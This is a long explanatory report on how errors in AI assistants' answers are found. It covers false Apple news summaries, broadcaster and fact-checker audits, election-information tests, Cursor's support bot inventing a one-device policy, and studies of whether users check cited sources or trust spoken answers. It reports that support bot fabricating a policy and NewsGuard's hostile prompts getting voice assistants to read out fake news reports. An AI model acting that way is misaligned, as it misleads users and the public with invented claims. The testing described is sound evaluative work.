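Apple brought Apple Intelligence to British iPhones in December 2024. One feature groups notifications and replaces them with a short AI-written summary. Within days, a summary of BBC News notifications included the words "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Police had arrested Mangione over the murder of the insurance executive Brian Thompson, but he had not shot himself, and the BBC had published no such story. The BBC complained to Apple that week.

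Another journalist, Ken Schwencke, caught Apple's summary feature shortening a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu to "Netanyahu arrested". Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, noted the error on 14 December. He understood that a small Apple model wrote these summaries on the phone. If so, Apple may have had no central log to review, leaving phone owners and newsrooms to catch the errors.

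In January 2025, Apple promised a software update "in the coming weeks", according to City AM's *Apple to fix AI tools after being accused of ‘misleading’ headlines*. By then, the feature had also produced false summaries saying that Rafael Nadal had come out as gay and, hours before the final began, that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship. On 16 January, about five weeks after the BBC's complaint, Apple switched off summaries for news and entertainment apps in a test version of its next iPhone software. The BBC had needed only days to find the problem, but it couldn't change the feature.

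The BBC also worked with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, on a much larger test of how often AI assistants misreport the news. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes how 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions that audiences had asked to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in late May and early June 2025. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether the assistant had added opinions to the broadcaster's reporting.

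They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. The most common were sourcing issues (31% of answers), followed by accuracy (20%) and context (14%).

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

The assistants were about equally accurate, with significant accuracy issues in 18% to 22% of their answers. Gemini differed mainly in that its answers were harder to check. It gave no link to a specific page in 42% of them, and in 54% it credited information to a source wrongly or in a way nobody could verify. One answer attributed its main points to CBC News, the Canadian broadcaster, but the five links below them all led elsewhere. The EBU suspects that asking for a particular broadcaster's material caused some of these problems, so ordinary users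 may have seen fewer of them. However, Strauss and colleagues, who made no such request in their count from the same spring, also found far fewer links in Gemini's answers than in those of its rivals.

Owning the source helped the journalists catch errors that most readers would have missed. ChatGPT told the German broadcaster ZDF that ZDF had no information on the World Cup, which ZDF knew was false. ChatGPT also wrote that police had reopened a murder investigation after the exoneration of Peter Sullivan, whose conviction a court had quashed after 38 years. The BBC article it cited made clear that police had reopened the case during his appeal, and the BBC's reviewer called the mistake unfair to the police. Gemini used a satirical Radio France segment as a source for a serious answer about Elon Musk. Some assistants invented links to the website of NRK, Norway's public broadcaster, which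 worried that readers would think it had quietly removed the stories.

Even expert reviewers could not finish checking when the source was missing. A journalist at the Swiss broadcaster SRF found that many of the figures in ChatGPT's description of China's exports weren't in either of the two cited sources. The journalist could establish that the citations were wrong, but SRF would have needed the log to tell whether ChatGPT had taken the figures from some other page or made them up.

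The assistants showed signs of improvement. In an earlier BBC test, 51% of 362 answers from December 2024 had significant issues. In the BBC's part of the new study, 37% of 237 answers did, even though the first test used paid versions of several assistants and the second used free ones. The methods differed slightly, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. Results also varied between broadcasters. DW, Germany's international broadcaster, found significant issues in 53% of the answers to its questions. Its journalists may have been stricter than the BBC's, or the assistants may have handled its material worse.

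Broadcasters are independent of AI companies, but they aren't neutral. They want assistants to display their content prominently, and CBC/Radio-Canada is one of several Canadian media organizations suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. They also have reputations to protect. In a separate BBC survey, 42% of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors. These interests give broadcasters a good reason to look for mistakes, but could also make them harsh judges of subjective criteria such as "sufficient context". Their interests matter less when the error is a false quotation or a dead link, which anyone can verify.

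In a press release, the EBU (2025) called for continued independent monitoring and raised the possibility of repeating the research on a rolling basis. No repeat seems to have appeared. The EBU still relied on the 2025 figures at a United Nations side event in Geneva in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The study tested models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced, so the 45% figure describes free assistants in mid-2025 rather than current ones.

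### Fact-checkers and researchers who ask their own questions

Fact-checkers often know the truth about a rumor before anyone has published it, even though they don't own the sources behind most answers. Full Fact began using this head start in February 2026. Its reporters put a neutral question about a claim to several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT shortly before publishing a fact check, and asked again after it appeared.

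In August, Full Fact reported 39 major errors from the first five months. Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window as real. Grok also misidentified a fire near Glasgow Central Station as the result of an Iranian missile strike on Tel Aviv. Full Fact's article doesn't give the total number of questions, so the error rate can't be calculated.

The second round of questions showed that a fact-checker can sometimes correct a model without the operator doing anything. After Full Fact published its articles, all the models that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture got it right, and in other cases Grok and a Gemini model cited the fact checks. But this was unreliable. Two Gemini models still described an AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real. Grok dropped a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York,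 but then said he was not the mayor.

Google and OpenAI both objected to Full Fact's method. Full Fact had used the companies' APIs, which let other software send requests to a model. OpenAI replied that this wasn't the typical ChatGPT experience and that Full Fact had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images and videos themselves. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when Google retested them. But Google ran its retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when Full Fact's articles were probably already online for Gemini to find, so the retest reveals little about what people saw while the rumors were spreading. Full Fact had sampled several models because outsiders can't tell which version an app is using.

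One-off tests can also miss changes in a model's answers over time. For its newer benchmark, Full Fact's team asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks, then scored the answers to 22 of them by hand. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehood on the more sensitive civic questions. But some gave outdated facts as current, and several presented a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. Answers could also change from one day to the next, which a person who asks only once would not know.

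Election rules are a good test of expertise because they change often and differ between places. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organization that studies extremism and disinformation, tested six models on them in June 2026 (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*). With advice from current and former election officials, ISD wrote 15 ordinary voter questions and five leading questions for each of ten US states. It asked each model every question in English and Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers.

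For the ordinary questions, the researchers first wrote full answers from official sources, including the deadlines, exceptions and upcoming changes a voter would need to know. An AI model then flagged possible problems, and seven analysts graded every answer by hand. They judged 29% of the English answers incomplete, outdated or inaccurate. In 12%, the information was outdated or wrong, which could have affected someone's ability to vote. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the election date as 4 November instead of 3 November.

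Another 16% of the English answers were correct but incomplete or unclear, for example leaving out a deadline or a way of proving identity. These answers are strong evidence for the value of outside experts, because omissions are hard for readers to spot, whereas the analysts had a list of everything the answer should contain.

The test also showed a pattern that no single voter could have seen. The analysts rated 71% of the English answers accurate and complete but only 55% of the Spanish ones, and every model did worse in Spanish. In English, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 89%, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 84%, and the other four scored between 61% and 66%. The models did much better on the leading questions, and none endorsed the false claim more than 4% of the time.

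De la Fuente and colleagues chose the ten states partly because their rules had changed or were in dispute, so the 29% is probably too high for the country as a whole. They asked each question only once and reached five of the six models through APIs, so OpenAI's objection to Full Fact's test applies to theirs too. The products also changed before the vote. On 20 October, OpenAI announced in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that ChatGPT now included voting information from Democracy Works, which compiles it with state and local election officials. The June results can't show how well ChatGPT answered after that change.

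Other outsiders kept testing until election day. In August, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reported a test by NPR and NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. They based their questions on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. On the eve of the vote, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported that chatbots were still getting voting facts wrong.

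Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) describe the largest of these tests in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The test collected 151,872 answers from seven AI products. It found large differences between products and a gap between English and Spanish. The answers contained about 1.57 million citations. Opening them all at one minute per link would take one person about 13 years of full-time work, so even well-funded outsiders must leave most of the checking to software or rely on samples.

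### Customers who compare notes

Customers can become outside checkers for one another when they post an answer in public. The best-known example is Cursor, an AI coding tool from the company Anysphere. In April 2025, Cursor began logging some customers out when they switched between devices. According to Fortune, a customer who asked the support team about this received an email from "Sam", an AI bot, which said the logouts were expected behavior under a new policy. The policy didn't exist, but eWeek quotes the email as calling one device per subscription "a core security feature".

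The customer posted about the reply on Reddit and Hacker News, two sites that many programmers read. dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, reports that other customers took the post as confirmation of a real change, and that several publicly canceled their subscriptions. Three hours later, a Cursor representative replied on Reddit that the company had no such policy and that the answer had come from an AI support bot. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, later apologized.

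The users had no source to check, and many of them believed the chatbot, although people often say that users caught the error. Their discussion brought a private email to the attention of an employee who knew the policy. Anysphere already had the email and could have found the error first.

Three hours is fast, but it covers only the time from the Reddit post to the reply. The detection delay, which is the time from an error until someone who can correct it learns of it, began when Sam first invented the policy. It isn't clear from the press reports when that was or how many customers received the same explanation.

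Cursor's customers also had several advantages. The answer was in writing, so they could quote it. The logouts affected many people at once, and these people used the same forums, which Cursor's staff evidently read. A train passenger who hears a wrong refund deadline on the phone has no written answer to quote, and may not discover the mistake until the company refuses the claim.

### What outsiders cannot ask

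All these checkers relied on answers they could request themselves or that somebody showed them. This works well for general questions. A researcher could call the train company and ask when Off-Peak refunds close, much as NewsGuard has tested voice assistants' spoken answers. If the company's knowledge base contained an outdated rule, a few calls would probably reveal it.

Random errors take more calls to detect. Suppose the assistant gives the wrong deadline in 1% of calls (an invented figure). A researcher who makes 50 test calls has about a 40% chance of hearing the error, and would need around 300 calls to raise the chance to 95%. Even then, the researcher would know only that the error exists and roughly how common it is. They could not identify the passengers who lost their refunds, because those names are in the company's records.

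Answers that depend on a customer's account are harder to test. To test the assistant in the company's app, a researcher would have to buy tickets, change plans and ask for refunds, at some expense. Researchers can sometimes stage a private situation, as in some audits of medical note software, but a staged case can differ from real ones in ways the researchers don't know about. Real customers have saved preferences, earlier conversations and unusual bookings. De la Fuente and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own test, which used no accounts or conversation history.

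Outsiders also can't hear other people's calls or read the logs unless the company agrees or the law requires it. A few have had more access. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, has seen some developers' internal evidence. Without such access, an outsider who catches the 28-day error can report it but can't tell what caused it.

### Why known cases make outside checking look better than it is

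The Apple summaries, the Cursor bot and the Air Canada chatbot are famous because somebody noticed the error and made it public. Lists of AI failures, such as the AI Incident Database with its entry *Cursor AI support bot ("Sam")*, consist entirely of such cases. If we used such a list to estimate how often people notice errors, we would get 100%, because the list leaves out errors that went unnoticed.

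A list of known errors can be misleading. Suppose a company's assistant gives 1,000 wrong answers in a year, 500 in a text chat with links and 500 on the phone. Outsiders notice 20 of the errors in the chat and one on the phone. The list then has 21 entries, all caught by outsiders, even though outsiders caught only 2.1% of the errors. It also makes the chat look 20 times as error-prone as the phone line, although both gave the same number of wrong answers. This is because errors on the phone are harder to see.

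In the same way, lists of known errors make detection look faster than it is. An error that people expose within three hours makes the news, but one that goes unnoticed for two years is missing from the list until someone finds it. The average delay among known cases therefore leaves out many of the longest delays.

The EBU and ISD tests largely avoid this problem because the researchers chose their questions in advance and counted both good and bad answers. Their percentages are real error rates for those questions, but they don't measure how many errors outsiders catch in everyday use. Measuring that would require taking a random sample of real conversations, which only the operator has, identifying the errors in it, and counting how many of those errors anyone outside the company had reported.

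## Do people check the sources they can see?

Letting users check an answer helps only if some of them do it. If hardly anyone opens the sources, hiding them may take away very little, and it would make more sense to rely on the logs or on outside checkers. Researchers have measured how often people open sources in several settings, and the rates are mostly low.

### How often people open a source

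*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) examined how people browsed on their own devices without an assigned task. In March 2025, 900 US adults let the researchers record the web pages they visited, including 91,121 visits to Google search pages. About 18% of the searches produced an AI Overview, the AI-written summary that Google puts above its results. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview.

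The true figure may be a little higher. Chapekis and colleagues counted only the first three cited links, and they collected the summaries in April, when Google may have changed the pages it cited. People who saw a summary also opened an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, and some may have done so to check the summary. But people who saw no summary opened a result in 15% of visits, and they were less likely to stop browsing at the search page (16% of visits, compared with 26%).

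People in experiments check more often. Ouyang and Narechania also had 12 undergraduates use each of the nine chat systems they surveyed and judge how accurate the answers were. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), participants asked ten questions of their own. ChatGPT answered in up to three sentences, and the software added zero, one or five citations. Participants could see a citation's web address by moving the pointer over it.

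In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues asked participants difficult factual questions, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. Participants saw an answer from "Theta", an invented assistant that was wrong half the time, and then gave their own. Half of Theta's answers came with three clickable sources. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) analyzes the logs of Asta, a set of AI tools for finding and summarizing scientific papers.

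| Study | Participants | What counted as checking | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | 900 US adults on their own devices | Clicking one of the first three cited links | About 1% of visits |
| Ding and colleagues | 197 people who saw citations | Moving the pointer over a citation | 9.8% of answers |
| Ouyang and Narechania | 12 students | Clicking a reference | About 12% on ChatGPT, the highest of the nine systems |
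| *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* | Users of Asta's paper-finding tool | Clicking a link | At least 15% of reports |
| Kim and colleagues | 308 US adults | Clicking at least one source | 26% of answers with sources |

The students' low rate is surprising, because judging accuracy was their whole task. They hovered over references more than they clicked, but less than 25% of the time on every system. Even so, they were satisfied with most systems. Ouyang and Narechania write that participants often agreed with an answer without looking at its references. With only 12 students, the differences between systems could easily be due to chance.

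Asta's higher rate may have little to do with checking. People use a paper-finding tool to find papers, so they click on them. In another Asta tool, which writes reports, the average click rate was 5.5% for reports that an AI judge rated high quality and 3.8% for those it rated low quality. If people had clicked mainly because they doubted a report, the low-quality reports would probably have had the higher rate.

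Participants also behave differently when a researcher is watching. Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues had 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud. They clicked on sources 63.8% of the time, compared with 25.8% in the online experiment. Someone searching alone at home is likely to click less than either group.

The way sources are displayed also affects how often people hover over them. In *Seeing to Think?* (2026), 372 people wrote essays with an AI system that showed its sources in one of four layouts. Each person saw about 26 citations. On average, people with sources in a sidebar hovered over them 33 times, and those with sources in a footer did so 26 times. Both groups did so significantly more than people who had to hover over or expand something to see the sources. These numbers probably overstate how much people read, since a pointer can cross a sidebar by accident.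 Still, if an operator's users must take an extra step to see sources, a low number of clicks doesn't show that they don't want them.

### What an unopened citation does

A citation can raise trust in an answer even among people who never open it. Participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The average was 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant, so one citation seems to have raised trust about as much as five.

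Some participants saw random citations taken from other people's questions. After accounting for demographics, Ding and colleagues found that citations raised trust by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, but that those that were random raised it by 0.27 less. They conclude that even random citations increase trust, though by these figures the net gain is only about 0.13 points. ChatGPT wrote each answer before the software searched Google for pages that seemed relevant to it, so even the "valid" citations weren't the answer's real sources.

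People gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they had checked. This may be because distrustful people check more, because what people find lowers their trust, or both. When participants checked a random citation, their average rating was 7.55, which was statistically indistinguishable from the rating for answers with no citation. Checking therefore seems to remove the unearned trust, but only for that answer, since participants who had checked a random citation did not rate later answers any lower.

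A visible citation can do harm because readers trust an answer more when it has a link, but the link protects them only if they open it. A passenger who reads "28 days" above a link to the regulator's guide may take the link as proof and not ask at the station. If the guide gives a different deadline, the passenger may be worse off than if the answer had come with no link and looked doubtful.

Kim and colleagues studied how people responded to answers from an AI system called Theta. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding sources raised participants' confidence in their own final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. The share who said they would ask a follow-up question fell from 65% to 47%. Twenty-nine participants wrote that they had rejected answers because there were no sources.

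But on balance the sources helped. When Theta added them, the share of participants who accepted its wrong answers fell from 78% to 68%, and the share who accepted its correct answers rose from 67% to 73%. The sources helped less when Theta also gave an explanation, reducing acceptance of wrong answers from 83% to 77%. Part of the rise in participants' confidence when Theta was wrong may have been justified, since some of them had opened a source and corrected the mistake.

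Unopened links also didn't appear to make people accept more wrong answers. When Theta was wrong, participants who had sources but didn't click them gave the right answer 24.2% of the time, compared with 19.5% when no sources were available. This comparison is imperfect because participants chose whether to click, and some may not have clicked because they already knew the answer.

Kim and colleagues used real, relevant and mostly accurate sources. The European broadcasters found that many AI products give worse ones. A link to an unrelated page can't correct a wrong deadline, but it may still reassure the passenger. Neither Kim's experiment nor Ding's tested whether people act on wrong answers that come with misleading links.

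Whether a link does more good than harm depends on how many people open it and how many it discourages from checking elsewhere. In Kim's experiment, when Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, 28% of participants clicked on a source, while the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell by 18 percentage points. If only 1% click, as on Google, the discouraging effect could easily be larger. Chapekis and colleagues found that people more often stopped browsing after an AI Overview, which is consistent with this, but many of them may have stopped because they had their answer.

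The effect on trust also varies. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer, sometimes with icons for its sources. The icons changed people's trust slightly at most, and any difference disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct.

### Whether expertise or stakes make people check

Researchers should be more likely than most people to check references, because they know how to look up a paper and a fake reference in their own work is embarrassing. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers, mostly in AI and computer security, about "ghost citations" and received 94 valid responses. Ghost citations are references to papers that don't exist, often because a language model invented them.

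The respondents described themselves as careful authors. Of the 75 who used AI tools, 65 said they always looked up a reference the tool gave them, even if it appeared perfect. But 41.5% of all respondents had at some point pasted a citation record from the internet without checking its content, and 13 of the AI users had cited a paper AI suggested without reading it in full. Xu and colleagues suspect that respondents overstated their diligence.

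Reviewers, who read a paper before a conference or journal accepts it, reported much less checking, though only 30 respondents answered these questions. Seven said they checked the reference list carefully, 18 skimmed it and five didn't check it. Two frequently clicked on a link to see whether the paper existed, and 15 did so rarely or never. When reviewers did look at references, they most often wanted to see whether the authors had left out important related work, and they can easily miss an invented reference that way.

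Xu and colleagues also examined what got past authors and reviewers. They ran software over 2.2 million citations in 56,381 papers from eight AI and security conferences, then checked the 2,530 suspicious ones by hand. They found invalid citations in 604 papers, or 1.07%. The share was 1.61% in 2025, up from an average of 0.89% over the previous five years. One incorrect title appeared in 16 papers, probably because authors had copied it from one another.

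These figures show that expert readers can repeatedly miss a false reference. The analysis covered only published papers, so we can't tell from it how many false references reviewers caught. The survey had no comparison group of ordinary users, so researchers may well check more than other people do. One reason they don't check more could be that they leave it to somebody else. When asked who is mainly responsible for verifying references, 91.5% of respondents named the authors and 3.2% named the reviewers.

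The evidence on stakes is weaker. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 US adults who used AI at least monthly, about 95% said they verified answers some of the time, and 38.9% said that an important or high-stakes subject led them to double-check. The 95% figure and a click rate of 1% can both be right, though they are hard to reconcile. A person who checks one answer in 100 can truthfully report checking sometimes, and the most common method, looking for more information online, wouldn't count as a click on the AI's own source.

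Warren and colleagues' experiment varied the stakes by showing participants an answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. Participants trusted the medical answers less than the others, whether the answers were right or wrong, so people were more cautious but not necessarily better at finding the error. Since participants saw only a screenshot, the experiment couldn't show whether this caution would have led them to open a source.

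Ding and colleagues recorded whether people checked sources and found no significant difference between political, factual, complex and other questions. But those categories reveal little about what a person stood to lose. Kim and colleagues paid every participant the same $3.75, so a wrong answer didn't reduce their pay. A passenger who could lose a £100 refund may check more often than anyone in these experiments, but none of the experiments tested that.

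### Whether a few checkers can protect everyone

Even if most users rarely check sources, a few who check often and report what they find could protect everyone, because an error reported by one person can be fixed for all users.

Some people do check the sources they can see. Kim and colleagues gave each participant four answers with sources. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a source, while 45 clicked one for all four answers. Those 45 people were 15% of the group but accounted for 57% of the answers checked.

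For these people to protect the rest, they also have to recognize the error and tell somebody who can fix it. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked on a source gave the right answer only 37% of the time. Kim and colleagues gave them no way to report an error. Xu and colleagues asked researchers what they would do about a suspicious reference in a published paper, and allowed more than one response. Of the 108 responses, 60 were to contact the authors, editors or conference chairs, and 48 were to check privately and do nothing more, or to ignore it. The researchers may not do what they said, and strangers using a help line may be less willing to make the effort. Asta's users gave a thumbs up or down to fewer than 2% of reports.

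A rough calculation shows how much error reporting depends on the click rate. Suppose a train company's chatbot gives every passenger the same wrong deadline, with a link to the correct rule. Suppose 37% of those who open the link notice the error, and one in ten of those report it (the one in ten is an invented figure).

- If 1% of passengers open the link, the company will receive its first report after about 2,700 wrong answers on average.
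- If 25% open it, as they did with wrong answers in Kim's experiment, the first report will come after about 110.

A busy chatbot could reach either number within days, so even the lower rate might be enough to catch a repeated error, provided somebody at the company reads the report. Only the passenger who receives a one-off error can catch it this way, and at a click rate of 1%, the chance that the company hears about it is about 1 in 2,700. A few diligent users, like employees who read a sample of calls, are much better at catching repeated errors than one-off ones.

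To catch the errors that other users encounter, the few people who check sources must also ask the same questions. In Ding's experiment, men, liberals and people in cities were more likely to check citations. If the people who check rarely ask about discounts for pensioners, for example, an error about those discounts could last much longer than the calculation suggests.

The studies that measured whether people check sources more often when an answer is wrong found no sign that they do, which makes the low average more worrying. Participants in Kim's experiment clicked on sources for 27.9% of wrong answers and 28.2% of correct ones when Theta gave no explanation, and for 22.1% and 25.0% when it did. Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the figures it gave, 213 million out of 430 million, come to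 about half. Participants accepted these answers less often than other wrong answers with explanations, but they weren't significantly more likely to open a source. In Ding's experiment, people given random citations checked them less than people given valid ones, perhaps because they had learned that the links were useless.

People may check more if the answer expresses doubt. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park put "I'm not sure" in front of some of a chatbot's answers. Participants opened the source for 70% of those answers and 30% of the others. But there were only six participants, and some of the results look odd. By the paper's figures, when participants hadn't opened the source, they accepted practically every answer with an unrelated source but only about 62% of those with a relevant one, even though they had no way to tell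 which was which. Even if the effect is real, it would help only when the model expresses doubt about the answers it gets wrong, and a model that misreads a refund rule may state the deadline with complete confidence.

So low click rates are a poor reason to hide sources. Participants in Kim's experiment clicked no source for about three quarters of the answers that had them, yet they accepted 72.6% of wrong answers with sources and 80.5% without. Click rates also leave out people who use a link later or on someone else's behalf. The link in the Air Canada chatbot's reply later helped to establish that the reply was wrong, and the broadcasters needed links to test the AI assistants' citations. Removing links makes both kinds of checking harder.

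## What people notice when they have only the answer

Many people ignore links to sources, and a caller to the train company's help line doesn't get any. A caller who hears "28 days" from the assistant has to judge the answer by how it sounds and what they already know. Most of the evidence suggests that people are bad at this, and slightly worse when they listen than when they read. That makes it much more important who keeps the source.

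### Hearing an answer instead of reading it

Gaiser and Utz (2024), in *Is Hearing Really Believing?*, ran the same online experiment twice, with 399 and then 398 people living in Germany. They told participants that the answers came from a new product called Yoursearch. One group read the answers as search results, and the other heard the same words in Amazon's Alexa voice. Each participant received six answers: two about health, two about plain facts (such as the number of bones in the human body) and two about what to do in a situation such as meeting a wolf. In each pair, one answer was accurate and the other contained something false, such as advice to feed the wolf. After each answer, participants rated how well "authentic", "believable" and "accurate" described it on a seven-point scale.

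The spoken answers scored higher overall, by 5.66 to 5.44 in the first experiment and 5.75 to 5.54 in the second. Both differences were small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, but the gap was wider for false answers.

| | Accurate answers | Inaccurate answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read, first experiment | 5.79 | 5.16 | 0.63 |
| Heard, first experiment | 5.79 | 5.48 | 0.31 |
| Read, second experiment | 5.84 | 5.24 | 0.60 |
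| Heard, second experiment | 5.94 | 5.56 | 0.38 |

False information therefore reduced the credibility of a spoken answer only about half to two thirds as much as that of a written one. But readers also did poorly, giving false answers more than 5 points on average on a scale with a midpoint of 4. Switching from voice to text lowered the rating of a false answer by only about a third of a point, so most of the problem would remain if the train company replaced its phone line with a chat that had no links.

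In Gaiser and Utz's first experiment, participants who found a topic more relevant to their lives distinguished less between accurate and inaccurate answers, though the researchers had expected the opposite. These participants may have skimmed the answers because they thought they already knew them.

The experiments collected ratings and didn't ask participants to point out mistakes, so the results don't show what share of listeners caught the bad advice about wolves. Participants also listened to recordings with nothing else to do. At home, people often talk to a speaker while cooking or tidying up, which could make them less critical.

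### Naming the source aloud

Gaiser and Utz also varied whether each answer credited a reputable source (such as an official authority or a public broadcaster), a weak one (such as a lifestyle magazine or a commercial website) or none. In the first experiment, leaving out the source lowered the ratings of written answers about as much as naming a weak one. Readers rated these answers 5.65 with a reputable source, 5.30 with a weak one and 5.37 with none. Listeners also gave lower ratings when the source was weak (5.40, compared with 5.80 for a reputable one), but they rated answers with no source 5.79, almost the same as those with a reputable one.

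Listeners behaved the same way in the second experiment (5.91 with no source, 5.81 with a reputable one), but this time readers didn't mind a missing source either (5.58 and 5.60). The paper's text reports that the effect of the source no longer differed significantly between voice and text, although its results table lists a significant difference for answers without a source. So it is fairly clear that listeners don't miss an unmentioned source, but less clear that readers are more alert to its absence.

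Naming a reputable source may do little to make people trust a spoken answer. Widjaya, Bermúdez and colleagues (2023) surveyed 256 people in the UK and interviewed nine of them for *Drivers of Trust in Generative AI-powered Voice Assistants*. They found no evidence that references made a generative voice assistant seem more reliable or trustworthy.

This is a poor reason to leave references out, because a reference should help people distrust bad answers as well as trust good ones. In the experiments with Yoursearch, a weak source did lower listeners' ratings. A company whose assistant relies on weak websites therefore has an incentive not to name them, since naming them hurts its credibility and, as far as these results show, omitting them doesn't. For the refund question, naming the source wouldn't help much anyway, because "According to our ticket rules" sounds equally convincing whether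 the deadline that follows is right or wrong.

### Why a voice might lower people's guard

In *Hearing or Reading*, a short article for the University of Tübingen, Utz offers two explanations. A human-like voice makes the exchange feel like a conversation with an intelligent being, and in conversation we usually assume that the other person is telling the truth. Speech is also harder to process because listeners, unlike readers, can't go back over it. One of the test answers listed the most common symptoms of appendicitis, followed by the claim that about 80% of patients don't have the typical symptoms. Listeners have to remember the first statement to notice the inconsistency.

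Ji, Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues (2024), who reviewed research on searching by voice, describe the second problem in more detail. Listeners have to hold what they hear in working memory while they make sense of it, which leaves less capacity for critical thinking. Sighted people find this harder than most people with visual impairments do, perhaps because they have less practice. Ji and colleagues also cite research in which people found information more believable when the voice sounded confident than when it sounded doubtful. *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026), a study of how people judge faked voices, points out that people also associate tone and pitch with a speaker's identity and intent. Speech software can read out a guess as smoothly as a fact, whereas a person who is guessing often sounds hesitant.

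A transcript on the phone's screen should help if the main problem is that people can't reread speech, but it may not if they believe the voice because it seems human. Gaiser and Utz tested neither explanation, and they cite some research that doesn't fit the second, including experiments in which learners found spoken instructions less tiring than written ones. Utz's article describes false information as "far more credible" when an assistant reads it out, but the difference was only about 0.3 points out of seven.

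Other studies have found no advantage for voice, or an advantage for text. Gaiser and Utz mention an experiment with messaging apps in which audio and text were about equally credible, and two older studies in which people preferred online news as text. People may also avoid asking a smart speaker about anything serious. Wardle, Urbani and Wang (2025), in *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior*, watched 27 people look up health questions on Google, ChatGPT and Alexa while thinking aloud. The participants considered Alexa convenient but too limited for detailed questions, and chose their tools partly by how serious the problem was. A passenger who calls a help line may not be able to choose a different tool.

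Gaiser has since completed a doctoral dissertation on the subject at IWM, a research institute in Tübingen. According to the institute's news item *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), people like the convenience of smart speakers and rarely question their answers. Gaiser suggests interactive functions for checking an answer, but expects them to work only if people use them instead of accepting the first reply. The research is about smart speakers that read out a single result. Newer voice assistants hold long, natural conversations, which could strengthen the feeling of talking to a person but also makes it easier to ask a follow-up question.

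### How often voice products repeat falsehoods

People's weak defenses matter more if voice products are often wrong. Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *Risky AI*, report a NewsGuard test of ChatGPT Voice, Gemini Live and Amazon's Alexa+. The testers tried 20 false claims about health, US politics, world news and foreign disinformation on each product, using three prompts for each claim. A neutral prompt asked whether the claim was true. A leading prompt assumed it was true and asked how or why it had happened. A hostile prompt told the product to write and read a script, such as a radio report, that presented the claim as fact. The breakdown by prompt type comes from a chart described in The Decoder's *ChatGPT and Gemini voice bots are easy to trick into spreading falsehoods*.

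| Prompt | ChatGPT Voice | Gemini Live | Alexa+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1 of 20 (5%) | 1 of 20 (5%) | 0 |
| Leading | 2 of 20 (10%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 0 |
| Hostile | 10 of 20 (50%) | 9 of 20 (45%) | 0 |
| All | 13 of 60 (22%) | 14 of 60 (23%) | 0 |

The headline figures of 22% and 23% come mostly from the hostile prompts. Someone who requests a fake news report knows it is fake, so the risk is to people who hear the recording later. Both ChatGPT and Gemini produced a radio-style segment about children of Ukrainian oligarchs dying in a fire in the Swiss resort of Crans-Montana, although no Ukrainians were known to be among the victims. Someone who finds that clip on social media hears a professional newsreader's voice but sees neither a source nor the prompt that produced it.

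The neutral row is the most relevant to a person who simply asks a question, and each of the two products failed once there. With 20 questions, the difference between one failure and none could easily be chance. The leading prompts are also realistic, since people who have heard a rumor may well ask why something happened rather than whether it did.

Amazon's Leila Rouhi credited Alexa+'s result to guardrails and to partnerships with news organizations, including the Associated Press, Reuters and more than 200 local newspapers. Blachez and colleagues also credit the partnerships in their report's subtitle, but they acknowledge in the text that the companies disclose too little about their products to explain the differences. The test didn't separate the two factors. Good news sources would help a product answer a neutral question about a rumor, but it can refuse a request for a fake radio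 report without consulting any news. NewsGuard also counted refusals as successes, so Alexa+'s perfect score doesn't show that it gives more correct answers to ordinary questions.

### Written answers without a usable source

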